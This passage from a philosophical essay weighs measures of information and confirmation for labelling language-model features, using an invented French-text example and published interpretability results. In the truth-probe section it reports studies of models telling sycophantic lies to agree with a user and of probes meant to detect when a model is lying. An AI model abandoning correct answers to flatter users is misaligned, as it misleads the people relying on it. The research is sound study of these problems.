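- Log-likelihood ratio: log₂ [(8,000 / 20,000) / (2,000 / 980,000)] = log₂ 196 ≈ 7.6
- Mutual information: 0.008 × 5.32 − 0.002 × 2.29 − 0.012 × 0.72 + 0.978 × 0.0116 ≈ 0.041

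The four terms in the last line are for French tokens where the feature is active, other tokens where it is active, French tokens where it is inactive, and all remaining tokens.

"Non-English" has a high posterior because it is rarely wrong when the feature is active. But a broader label's posterior is always at least as high as that of any narrower label it includes, so choosing by posterior alone would lead to the vaguest label available, such as "text".

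Subtracting the prior corrects for this, since "text" then scores zero. Non-English text still scores highest, but only 0.01 above French, because widening the label adds 0.19 to the posterior and 0.18 to the prior.

The log-ratio measure favors rare kinds of text. A signal can make non-English text at most five times as probable, because such text already makes up a fifth of the corpus. French legal text makes up only a thousandth, so a signal can make it 90 times as probable and still leave it unlikely, at 9%.

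The log-likelihood ratio puts the labels in the opposite order. It compares how often the feature is active on tokens that have the property with how often it is active on tokens that lack it. The feature is active on 90 percent of French legal tokens and 0.9 percent of all other tokens, a ratio of 100. It is active on 5 percent of non-English tokens and 0.0125 percent of English tokens, a ratio of 400. The non-English label ranks higher because the feature is so rarely active on English tokens, so safety from error decides the ranking again.

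Mutual information depends on coverage as well as the size of the log-ratio, because it weights each log-ratio by how often that combination of signal and condition occurs. The terms for active tokens with the property are 0.0009 × 6.49 for French legal text, 0.008 × 5.32 for French and 0.0099 × 2.31 for non-English text, which are close to the totals in the table. French legal text has the largest log-ratio but accounts for few tokens. A rare property can never score highly. Even a feature that was active on all the French legal text and nothing else would share only 0.011 bits with that property.

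Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative association. The feature shares 0.022 bits with "non-English text" and the same amount with "English text", because both labels divide the corpus in the same way. We need one of the other measures to determine which of the two the feature indicates.

If we added the label "one of the 10,000 tokens on which the feature is active", all five measures would give it the highest score that any label could get for this feature. They disagree about the three existing labels because none of those labels matches the feature's activity exactly, and the measures give different weights to each kind of mismatch.

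The measures agree more when we fix the label and compare features. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* sets out a condition of Roberto Festa's that explains why. Festa counts a measure as incremental only if it depends on the prior and the posterior alone and, for a fixed prior, increases with the posterior. The difference, the log-ratio and the log-likelihood ratio all meet this condition. Suppose a second feature is active on 3,000 tokens, all of them French. All three measures then rank it above the original feature as a signal of French, because its posterior is 1 and the original's is 0.8. Mutual information, which also depends on how often a signal occurs, is higher for the original feature, at 0.041 bits compared with 0.017. The choice of incremental measure therefore matters less to a researcher looking for the best French feature than to one looking for the best label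 for a given feature.

### Who is committed to a measure

Most of the theories covered so far do not rank conditions by any of these measures. Shea's definitions depend only on whether a probability changes, and Millikan gives no measure of strength. Scarantino and Piccinini hold that a signal carries more information the more it raises a probability, but they don't say whether to measure the increase as a difference or a ratio. Their 2010 paper therefore leaves open whether the feature carries the most information about non-English text or about French legal text.

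Scarantino (in his later theory), Skyrms and Isaac use the log-ratio measure to describe how a signal changes the probability of every state, not to select the state with the highest value. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao use posteriors for informational content, and they also include the value for every state.

Theories that base content on the single strongest connection need a way to rank connections. Usher's first condition gives the same order as the log-ratio measure, Rupert's success rates often give a similar one, and Eliasmith and Heemskerk use mutual information. None of these authors uses the log-likelihood ratio to determine content.

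Dretske's own measure of the information a signal carries about a state is the state's surprisal (log₂ of 1 divided by its prior) minus the average uncertainty that remains after the signal. Scarantino objects that this remaining uncertainty is an average over all the states, so it can't reflect which of them the signal made more probable. In Dretske's four-state example, each state has a surprisal of 2 bits, and about 1.04 bits of uncertainty remain. By this measure, the signal carries about 0.96 bits about *every* state, including the three it makes less probable. When the priors differ, the rarest state gets the highest figure whatever the signal was.

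Scarantino replaces this with the log-ratio measure because its sign shows whether the probability rises or falls, and because its weighted average is Shannon's mutual information. The first reason applies equally to the difference and the log-likelihood ratio. The second connects the measure to communication theory but doesn't justify treating the condition with the highest score as the signal's content. Scarantino doesn't claim that it does, and he presents his choice of measure as provisional.

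Isaac also defends the log-ratio by appealing to a prominent theory of inference, on which we should adopt the probabilities that fit the evidence and have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from our old ones. Since this divergence is calculated from log-ratios, Isaac concludes that they describe what we can infer from a signal. But when the evidence is simply that a signal occurred, this rule yields the ordinary posteriors, which all the measures already use, so it leaves open how to score the change from the old probabilities.

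### Arguments from confirmation theory

Philosophers of science have debated these formulas for decades as measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's distinction between how firm a hypothesis is and how much firmer it has become explains part of the table, since the posterior measures firmness and the difference measures an increase in firmness. But it doesn't explain why French legal text scores highest on one measure and non-English text on another, because the log-ratio and the log-likelihood ratio both measure increases.

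Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, showed that many well-known arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory are valid on some measures and invalid on others, which he called the problem of measure sensitivity. He found good reasons to prefer the difference measure to the log-ratio, but no compelling reason to prefer it to the log-likelihood ratio.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, describe four hypotheses whose probabilities rise from 0.02 to 0.32, from 0.15 to 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.70 to 0.98. Eight measures from the literature rank these increases in eight different orders. The rise from 0.15 is largest as a difference, the rise from 0.02 is largest as a ratio, and the rise from 0.70 removes the largest share of the remaining doubt.

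Isaac traces the log-ratio measure to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as described by Good, the statistician behind the crow example, but Crupi and colleagues cite Good's 1950 book for the likelihood ratio. The two measures give opposite rankings for the French-text feature, so the attribution matters to anyone who appeals to Good's authority.

#### Irrelevant additions

The philosopher Peter Milne defended the log-ratio as the "one true measure" of confirmation. The log-ratio's best-known difficulty concerns irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. Evidence for quantum mechanics also raises the probability that both quantum mechanics and some unrelated claim are true. Many Bayesians accept this but think the evidence should support the combined hypothesis less than it supports quantum mechanics alone. Brössel reports in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* that the log-ratio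 fails this requirement, while the difference and the log-likelihood ratio meet it.

This is because the log-ratio depends on how probable the evidence is given the hypothesis, which an irrelevant addition leaves unchanged. The same is true of features. Suppose a tenth of the tokens of every kind come from documents collected in January, and the feature is just as active on these as on the rest. "French text collected in January" then applies to 2,000 tokens, and the feature is active on 800 of them. Its prior is 0.002 and its posterior 0.08, so it becomes 40 times as probable, as "French text" does. The difference between posterior and prior falls from 0.78 to 0.078, the log-likelihood ratio from 7.6 to 5.4 bits, and mutual information from 0.041 to 0.003 bits.

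This argument applies to natural information, at least for a theory that assigns only one content. Such a theory shouldn't rank "French" and "French and collected in January" equally. A tie is less of a problem for Skyrms or Scarantino, whose theories can list both.

#### Certainty and informativeness

Crupi and colleagues argue from a different starting point, that inductive logic should extend deductive logic. Evidence that proves a hypothesis should therefore count as stronger support than any evidence that doesn't. Of the eight measures they examine, only one equivalent to the log-likelihood ratio satisfies this principle. They then show how to repair the other seven. If we divide each one by the value it would have had if the evidence had settled the matter, all seven turn into the same new measure, Z. When evidence raises a probability,

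Z = [P(C|R) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Z is the actual rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise. For the French-text feature, Z is 0.09 for French legal text, 0.80 for French text and 0.99 for non-English text. Crupi and colleagues also support Z with an experiment on how people reason about evidence.

A related requirement, which Fitelson calls Logicality, is that any hypothesis the evidence proves should get the maximum score. This suits a theory of proof better than a theory of content. For Dretske's signal that a figure is a square, "square" and "rectangle" must tie, because the signal proves both. That tie is acceptable when assessing arguments, but a theory that assigns the signal a single content needs a way to break it.

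The philosopher Franz Huber proposed a requirement that breaks such ties. If two hypotheses have nearly the same posterior, the more informative one (the one with the lower prior) should score higher. "Square" then scores higher than "rectangle". Brössel uses cases of this kind to prove that no measure can satisfy both Huber's requirement and Logicality. The difference and the log-ratio satisfy Huber's requirement, while the log-likelihood ratio and Z satisfy Logicality.

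Huber's requirement seems closer to what a theory of content needs. Together with the requirement about irrelevant additions, it would leave the difference measure as a strong candidate. But on the French-text feature, that measure favours "non-English" over "French" by only 0.01, and the order would reverse if non-English text had made up 22 percent of the corpus instead of 20 and the posterior had stayed the same. It is hard to believe that the feature's content depends on such a small difference in the corpus.

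Brössel lists nine measures of incremental confirmation. For this feature, six rank non-English text highest and three rank French legal text highest. Mutual information ranks French text highest, but none of the nine measures does, so confirmation theory does not support that result.

The rankings above require only that a measure put cases in the right order. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, also requires that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in support, as with degrees of temperature. He argues that only the log-likelihood ratio is then a good candidate. This requirement doesn't affect Usher, who needs only an order. It doesn't undermine Skyrms's averaging of log-ratios either, because their average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is useful whether or not the individual log-ratios measure support.

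### A different question for each measure

Some philosophers have stopped looking for one correct measure because no one has found it. James Joyce, whom Brössel quotes, holds that the measures capture "different, but entirely legitimate, concepts of evidence". Carnap had already observed that scientists sometimes argue in vain because they use one word for two ideas. Festa and Cevolani trace the many incremental measures to significantly different intuitions about confirmation.

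Brössel finds this pluralism attractive but thinks its defenders still have to show that a complete theory of confirmation needs more than one measure, and to explain what distinguishes the useful measures from arbitrary formulas.

Mann (2024), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, makes part of the case for informational measures. The log-ratio relates one sign to one thing it might signify. Averaging it over everything the sign might signify gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaging that over all the signs gives mutual information. For the French-text feature, with "French" and "everything else" as the things it might signify, the three figures are 5.32, 3.80 and 0.041 bits. They differ so much because the first covers only active tokens that are French, the second covers all active tokens, and the third covers all tokens in the corpus. Mutual information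 is bound to be small here because the feature is active on only 1 percent of tokens.

We can also partly meet Brössel's second demand by asking who would use each measure. Someone who had to guess a property of each active token with as few errors as possible would use the posterior. Someone looking for French legal text would use the log-ratio, because they could find 90 percent of it by searching only the active tokens, which make up 1 percent of the corpus. Someone who wanted to improve yes-or-no predictions over the whole corpus would use mutual information. None of them would be making a mistake, even if they all used the same feature.

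If content is a whole profile, it is easy to accept several measures. Scarantino's definition gives a posterior and a log-ratio for each state. From a posterior of 0.8 and a log-ratio of 5.32 we can recover the prior, 0.02, and from those two probabilities we can calculate the difference, the log-likelihood ratio and Z. For mutual information we also need to know how often the feature is active. The measures are therefore different summaries of the same facts. Godfrey-Smith took a similar view of posteriors and changes in probability, and Scarantino agrees with him that we probably don't need to choose between them.

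A theory that assigns the feature a single content has to choose between the measures, because the choice determines which tokens count as errors. The feature is active on 7,100 tokens that are French but not legal. It misrepresents all of them if its content is "French legal text", but represents them all correctly if its content is "French text". Treating these verdicts as answers to different questions would leave the theory without an account of when the feature is wrong. So Usher and Heemskerk each need a reason to prefer their own measure.

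Heemskerk compares mutual information with correlational information and chooses mutual information because it better fits the methods of cognitive neuroscience. This fit is evidence about what cognitive neuroscientists measure. They may prefer mutual information because they want to know how much an observer could learn from a neuron on average, which is a different question from what the neuron represents.

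A more specific reason to use mutual information for a language model is that it measures the kind of improvement that pre-training rewards. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If a model used the feature to predict some property as well as possible, its average penalty would fall by exactly the mutual information between the feature and the property.

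But this reason depends on what the network is trained to do. It also favours the next token as the property to predict, since the model isn't trained to classify texts as French. Someone who accepts this reason is using the system's task to choose both the measure and the candidates, as Shea uses a task function to choose among correlations. With a different task, the same argument could favour a different measure. For a network trained to flag French legal documents and penalised heavily for each one it missed, a signal that rarely misses them would be more useful than one that reduces uncertainty across the whole corpus.

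## Which cases fix the probabilities

Every probability so far for the French-text feature comes from one invented corpus. A different corpus would give the same feature different probabilities, and perhaps a different best label. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, a property can be common in one class and rare in another, and nothing about the case determines which class to use.

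### One bacterium in many seas

Millikan's main example is the bacterium whose magnets lead it north. Scarantino names one of these bacteria Little John and asks how probable it is that there is less oxygen to the north, given that its magnets point that way. Someone who takes probabilities to be frequencies would work out what share of the bacteria whose magnets point north have less oxygen in that direction.

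The answer depends on which bacteria are counted. Suppose the share is 95 percent in the northern hemisphere and 5 percent in the southern, where north leads up instead of down. If the ocean's bacteria divide equally between the hemispheres, the share for the whole ocean is 50 percent, which is no better than a guess. Millikan also imagines a star-shaped patch of sea with Little John at its centre. If 70 percent of the bacteria in the star live north of the equator, the share for the star is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, or 68 percent. Little John lives in the northern hemisphere, the ocean and the star, and the figure for each region is correct.

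Under Millikan's later rule, which counts only the cases that the animal or its species has sampled, the figure for Little John is 95 percent. The rule excludes the star, because no bacteria ever sampled the sea in that pattern.

Shea accepts any region where one reason explains the correlation, so he does not try to define a single correct class. The northern hemisphere qualifies, as does any part of it, but the whole ocean does not, because the correlation reverses at the equator. The strength of the correlation then depends on what we want to explain or predict. We measure it where a behaviour became established to explain how that happened, and where the system will operate next to predict whether the behaviour will succeed.

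For Scarantino, the probability depends on the background data. It is 0.95 if the data include Little John's hemisphere, and 0.5 if they include only that he lives in the sea.

| Theory | Cases that count | Little John | A trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Those the user or its species sampled | Northern waters | The training text |
| Shea | Any region where one reason explains the correlation | Northern waters, or any part of them | The training text for how the feature got its role, users' text for future success |
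| Scarantino | Whatever the background data specify | Depends on what the data include | Depends on what the data include |

Only Millikan's answer is meant to pick out one domain, and the argument for treating the training text as a network's domain depends on that answer. Shea's answer gives two domains, but his theory bases content on how behaviour became established, so the training text is the domain that matters for content.

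Scarantino's answer leaves the choice open because, even if we use the data available to the actual receiver, it is unclear what data are available to the later layers of a network. One candidate is the text the model has already processed. After 500 words of French, the next token is almost certain to be French whether or not the feature is active, so the feature would carry almost no incremental information about the language. Using the preceding text would also give the feature a new domain for every prompt, which suits a theory of what a receiver can learn but not a theory that assigns a feature one lasting content.

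### When French rises from 2 to 90 percent

Suppose a French publisher runs the model on 1,000,000 tokens of its own text, 900,000 of them French. The network has not changed, and the feature is still active on 40 percent of French tokens and about 0.2 percent of others, so it is active on 360,000 French tokens and 204 others.

| Measure for "French text" | Original corpus | Publisher's text |
|---|---|---|
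| Prior | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Posterior | 0.80 | 0.9994 |
| Posterior minus prior | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Log-ratio measure, in bits | 5.32 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, in bits | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The log-ratio measure falls because a token that already has a 90 percent chance of being French can become at most 1.11 times as likely to be French. The posterior rises because the publisher's text has few non-French tokens that could activate the feature. The log-likelihood ratio stays the same because the feature is active at the same rate as before on French tokens and on other tokens. Its activity multiplies the odds that a token is French by 196, from 1:49 to 4:1 in the original corpus and from 9:1 to about 1,760:1 in the publisher's text.

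The feature still carries positive information about French, so theories that require only a rise in probability give the same answer as before. On Skyrms's theory, the content changes even though the network has not, because the feature's vector for "French" and "everything else" goes from ⟨5.3, −2.3⟩ to ⟨0.15, −7.5⟩. Scarantino's profile changes too, but he can accept both profiles because they are relative to different data. For Shea and Millikan, the new text doesn't affect content unless the network learns from it. Usher's first condition gives the same result for "French" because it compares rates of activity.

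It would be strange if a feature came to represent something different because someone ran the model on a French novel. A theory of representation therefore has reason either to define its domain by past cases, as Shea and Millikan do, or to use a measure that doesn't depend on how common each language is.

The second option works only if the feature's rates of activity stay the same. The feature is active on 5 percent of non-English tokens in the original corpus. In the publisher's text, nearly all non-English tokens are French, so if the other languages keep their old proportions, the rate rises to 39 percent and the log-likelihood ratio for "non-English text" rises from 8.6 to 11.6 bits. Even the rate for French would change if the publisher specialised in law, because the feature is active on 90 percent of French legal tokens but 37 percent of other French ones.

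This suggests that if a label describes what a feature responds to, the feature's rate of activity on text with that label should stay about the same when the mixture of texts changes. "French" passes this test in the example and "non-English" fails. The test can rule out labels that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow, because a label specifying the exact text up to the current token would pass most reliably of all.

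### One neuron and four datasets

Relying on one dataset can give a misleading picture of what a neuron responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, picked neurons at random, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with the dates of events, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

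The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was weak evidence that the direction was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. Sentences in the same part of a region tend to have similar meanings, so the ten most extreme sentences from a dataset along any direction often have something in common.

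They also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of pairs of neurons and words in any one dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four datasets. Some correlations held widely, but someone looking at one dataset could not have identified them.

Sparse autoencoders came later, partly to find directions with a single meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes built on their features on eight test sets that differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. These probes often did worse than probes trained without the autoencoder. This shows that combinations of features can predict poorly on new data, but not that any single feature changed what it responds to.

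Surrounding text also affects which features are active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper to a prompt changed the set of active features more than altering the punctuation or replacing a word did.

### Directions for truth

Researchers have tested most thoroughly for directions that distinguish true statements from false ones, because a reliable one might reveal when a model is lying. They usually train a linear probe on one kind of labelled statement and test it on another. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Like the log-likelihood ratio, the AUROC doesn't depend on what share of the statements are true, so a change in that share can't explain a fall in the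 score.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. It would explain these scores if the probes detected whether the city and country match, which coincides with truth only when the statement has no "not". Probes from the middle layers did well on both forms.

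Other changes caused problems even in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without it.

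In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets that included trivia, biology and arithmetic. Two of the trivia datasets gave directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and their probes transferred well. Most other pairs were below 0.5 and transferred badly. A probe trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh.

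"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of this. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Two probes with a similarity of 0.3 would therefore share much more than expected by chance, even if they shared too little to be interchangeable.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical combinations of statements and on question answering, if the model was capable enough. But the paper adds that such probes may not measure truth.

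Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In Llama 3.3 70B, they found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so there was a general direction that training on one kind of truth didn't find.

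In one dataset, Ying and colleagues prompt the model to pretend to be dishonest and count *true* statements as lies because these defy the instruction. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truth. This result has a simpler explanation than a change of content. If the probe partly tracked literal truth, we should expect a score below 0.5, because its labels were reversed.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

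In most of these experiments, researchers compare probes trained on different data, and the probes usually point in different directions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept one direction fixed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To avoid finding a direction that only tracked what the model was about to say, they included versions of each question in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers.

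They then replayed a conversation in which the model appears to describe the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly in place along the same direction, but answers to questions about chakras swapped sides, so the false ones now looked factual. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to 0 on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on the general ones. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories caused much less change.

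Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the direction may have indicated "what this speaker would treat as true", and answers to the general questions could not distinguish that from truth. The experiments used only a few conversations. They also measured the activations after the model had been given an answer, so they do not show whether the direction influences what the model says.

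### What changes with fine-tuning

The cases so far changed the text and kept the network the same, but fine-tuning changes the network itself. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks, including arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra ran the same test texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and read both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.

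The raw activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every comparison. The autoencoder's coefficients changed much more. After 2,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. Some features with no obvious connection to the task also changed.

The geometry of the activations helps explain the contrast between the two measures. If two activations of equal length have a similarity of 0.96, the second has a component at right angles to the first that is 28 percent of its length, which is enough to push many coefficients across their thresholds. Because the texts were identical, the change must come from the network rather than the mixture of data. But Chopra's similarity scores don't show which properties of text a feature came to occur with.

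How much fine-tuning disturbs features seems to vary. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found a much larger change in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's representations before and after fine-tuning scored 0.40 on another measure of similarity, which also has a maximum of 1, and the paper concludes that the directions themselves had changed. Penalising the network for moving its activations away from the originals limited the damage.

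The method of comparison can also create apparent changes. Researchers sometimes compare a model before and after chat training by fitting one dictionary to both versions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the penalty for using too many features can remove a feature from the original model's half of the dictionary even though that model has it, so chat training appears to have created the feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) avoids this particular problem by using the original model's autoencoder throughout, relying on earlier evidence that such autoencoders transfer well to instruction-tuned models.

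Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after chat training. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both Llama 70B and Llama 8B before chat training, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively afterward. Because they trained new probes for each version, the result shows that the models' representations of the two kinds of truth became less similar. It does not show that one fixed direction acquired a new meaning.

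### Narrow samples and changed networks

This evidence counts against using the training distribution as the domain only if a complete count over that distribution would still give a feature the wrong content. The BERT results don't meet this condition. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so the novels and Wikipedia passages were slices of text like its training data, and a count over all of it would have included both patterns. The reversal on negated statements doesn't meet the condition either, because ordinary text contains many negations, and a count that included them would show that the directions in the early layers don't track truth. Where truth probes fail to transfer, the results mostly show that a few thousand labelled examples are a poor substitute for the training text, especially since probes trained on more varied examples did better.

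The reversal during a conversation is harder to classify. If the later layers use the direction in the same way throughout, "what this speaker would treat as true" may be the correct label, and the general questions were too narrow a sample. If they use it differently in role play, a single count over the training text would average two domains and hide the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along a direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation, which favours two domains. But they pushed the activations at a different position in the text from where they had measured the reversal, so the question remains open.

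Fine-tuning is the clearest evidence against using the pre-training text alone. It can change which tokens activate a feature, so counts made with the original network may be out of date. Running the fine-tuned network over the old text would still leave out the fine-tuning examples. Millikan's and Shea's theories can both include those examples, but a label that a researcher gave a feature before fine-tuning still needs to be retested afterwards.

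## Whether every state carries information about nearly everything

Even with the right domain, a theory can count too much as information. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of light-sensitive cells in the human eye. Activity in these cells makes it more probable that photons are striking the retina, but also that the day is sunny, that the person is awake and that shops are open. If a state represented everything it made more probable, this activity would represent all of these things.

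The correlation in this example can be strong. Suppose the cells respond to daylight from six in the morning to six in the evening, and shops open from nine to five. At a random moment, the probability that shops are open is 8/24, or 1/3. When the cells are active, it is 8/12, or 2/3, which is twice as high.

### Exact independence is rare

Under Scarantino's definition and Shea's notion of plain correlational information, a signal carries information about a condition if the condition is even slightly more or less probable with the signal than without it.

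The French-text feature in the invented corpus is active on 1 percent of tokens. A property is independent of the feature only if the feature is active on exactly 1 percent of the tokens with that property. For a property that 1,050 tokens have, the feature would need to be active on 10.5 of them, which is impossible. If probabilities are corpus frequencies, the feature therefore carries some information about every property whose token count isn't a multiple of 100.

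Independence is unlikely even where it is possible. If someone marks 1,000 tokens at random, the chance that the feature is active on exactly 10 of them, as independence requires, is about one in eight. In about 42 percent of draws it is active on more than 10, so a token is more likely to be marked given that the feature is active on it.

Shea takes probabilities to be underlying chances, not counts. On that view these accidents disappear, because random marks have no tendency to accompany French. The correlation between daylight and opening hours remains, and text is full of similar correlations, since a document's language correlates with its subject, source and punctuation. Such correlations make independence the exception, but they don't prove that every state carries information about everything.

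### Conditions built from the signal

Another argument requires no facts about the world. Let R be a signal that is neither certain nor impossible, and let X be any condition that sometimes holds when R occurs. Then

P(R and X | R) = P(R and X) / P(R) > P(R and X), because P(R) < 1.

Suppose someone tosses a coin for each token. When the feature is active, the probability of "the feature is active and the coin lands heads" rises from 0.005 to 0.5, although the coin is independent of the feature. This condition scores log₂ [1 / P(R)], or 6.64 bits, on the log-ratio measure. That is more than French legal text scores and the most that any condition can score for this feature. "The feature is active and the coin lands tails" scores the same, so the feature carries positive information about two conditions that can't both hold.

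The condition doesn't have to mention the signal. Any list of tokens drawn from the 10,000 active ones also scores 6.64 bits.

A similar construction, "R or X", meets Dretske's demand for certainty, because it is certain given R and usually wasn't certain before. Adding it to what the signal carries is harmless, since it follows from R alone, whereas "R and X" goes beyond R by adding X, which can be anything.

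### Contents that don't combine

Dretske's definition lets us reduce any finite number of pieces of information in a signal to a single message. If the signal makes each of several conditions certain, it also makes their conjunction certain, along with everything that follows from it. But a signal that raises the probability of each condition may not raise the probability of their conjunction, and even if it does, it may not raise the probability of everything that follows from the conjunction.

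A state can raise the probability of a condition while lowering the probability of something that the condition entails. Learning that a die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a 2 from 1/6 to 1/3, but lowers the probability of a prime number from 1/2 to 1/3, even though 2 is prime. The French-text feature could behave this way too. Suppose legal text in all languages makes up 10 percent of the corpus, and the feature is never active on legal text in other languages. When the feature is active, French legal text is then 90 times as probable, but the probability of legal text falls from 0.10 to 0.09.

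It can also fail for a conjunction, as in the earlier case of a die that shows 1 or 2. That signal supports both "2 or 3" and "1 or 3", but rules out 3, the only result that satisfies both.

These failures limit the charge of triviality in one respect, because a state that carries information about one condition doesn't automatically carry information about everything connected with it. They also make the remaining contents harder to summarise, since there may be no most specific content that implies the others.

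### Too many carriers and too many contents

People who call a theory of information trivial may be making either of two complaints. One is that too many states carry information. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that natural correlations are everywhere, and that some of them aren't even causal. For example, the position of Polaris indicates geographic north, although neither causes the other. Shea and Scarantino accept that information is this common. Artiga and Sebastián's objection that information doesn't show which states are representations falls under this complaint. It counts against a theory on which carrying information is enough to make a state a representation, but neither Shea nor Scarantino holds one.

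The other complaint is that a single signal has too many contents, and so no definite message. Accepting that information is everywhere does not answer this, because the two complaints are independent. A theory could restrict information to brains and still give each brain state a thousand contents, or it could let every pebble carry information about exactly one thing.

### What each filter excludes

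Philosophers and machine learning researchers have proposed several ways to restrict the conditions that count. The table applies them to the examples above.

| Filter | "Shops are open" | "Active and heads" | Labels left for the French-text feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum strength | Stays | Stays | All three, if the signal must double the probability |
| Natural properties only | Depends on the list | Excluded | Perhaps none |
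| Non-accidental link | Stays, unless the link must be causal | Stays, unless the link must be causal | All three |
| Strongest correlate | Excluded | Ties for first on the log-ratio measure | At most one, depending on the measure |
| Limited decoder | Stays | Stays | All three |
| Role in explaining success | Excluded | Excluded | "French text", with "the next word is French" as a rival |

Requiring a minimum strength is meant to exclude weak correlations. If a signal must at least double a condition's probability, the feature would have to be active on at least 20 of the 1,000 randomly marked tokens, which happens in about 3 draws in 1,000. But the requirement works badly for rare properties. If someone marks only 50 tokens, a single active one is enough, and that happens in about 4 draws in 10. The requirement also fails to exclude "active and heads", which passes any log-ratio threshold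 that French text passes. Finally, using one threshold for every purpose assumes that the same value suits them all, which Shea denies.

Restricting conditions to natural properties blocks the argument that uses constructed conditions, since nobody would count "active and heads" as natural. The restriction still allows correlations among natural properties, such as sunlight and being awake. It also assumes a ranking of properties that doesn't come from the probabilities. If the ranking comes from the sciences, as Rupert proposes, French may not qualify as natural. A standard loose enough to include French will probably include legal French too.

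Requiring a non-accidental link excludes the randomly marked tokens but not the shops, because the cycle of day and night explains why their hours correlate with activity in the eye. "Active and heads" probably remains too, since it is no accident that it never holds without the signal. Requiring the condition to cause the signal would exclude both, but it would also exclude the low oxygen that Millikan's bacteria find by swimming north. Any version of the non-accidental requirement assumes we can tell when a correlation has a single explanation, which is difficult for a corpus that people gathered in many ways.

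Selecting only the strongest correlate addresses the complaint that a state has too many contents, because it leaves at most one. But without a restricted list of candidates, the strongest correlate is the signal itself or, if we exclude that, something too close to the sensor. This filter therefore requires such a list and a measure for ranking the candidates.

Limiting the decoder excludes information that no permitted decoder could extract, which matters for whole patterns of activation. It excludes nothing from a single on/off signal, so the signal still carries information about shops. Limiting the decoder also requires a reason to prefer one family of decoders.

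Requiring a correlation to help explain the system's success rules out the most correlations. The eye's cells help a person to see, and their correlation with opening hours could explain this only through their correlation with light. The coin explains nothing about how a model predicts text. This is also the only one of the six filters that addresses the complaint about carriers, because smoke has no task to succeed at. But it assumes the most, because the system must have a history that gives it a task, and there must be an objective answer to which correlation best explains its success.

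### Covariation and truth

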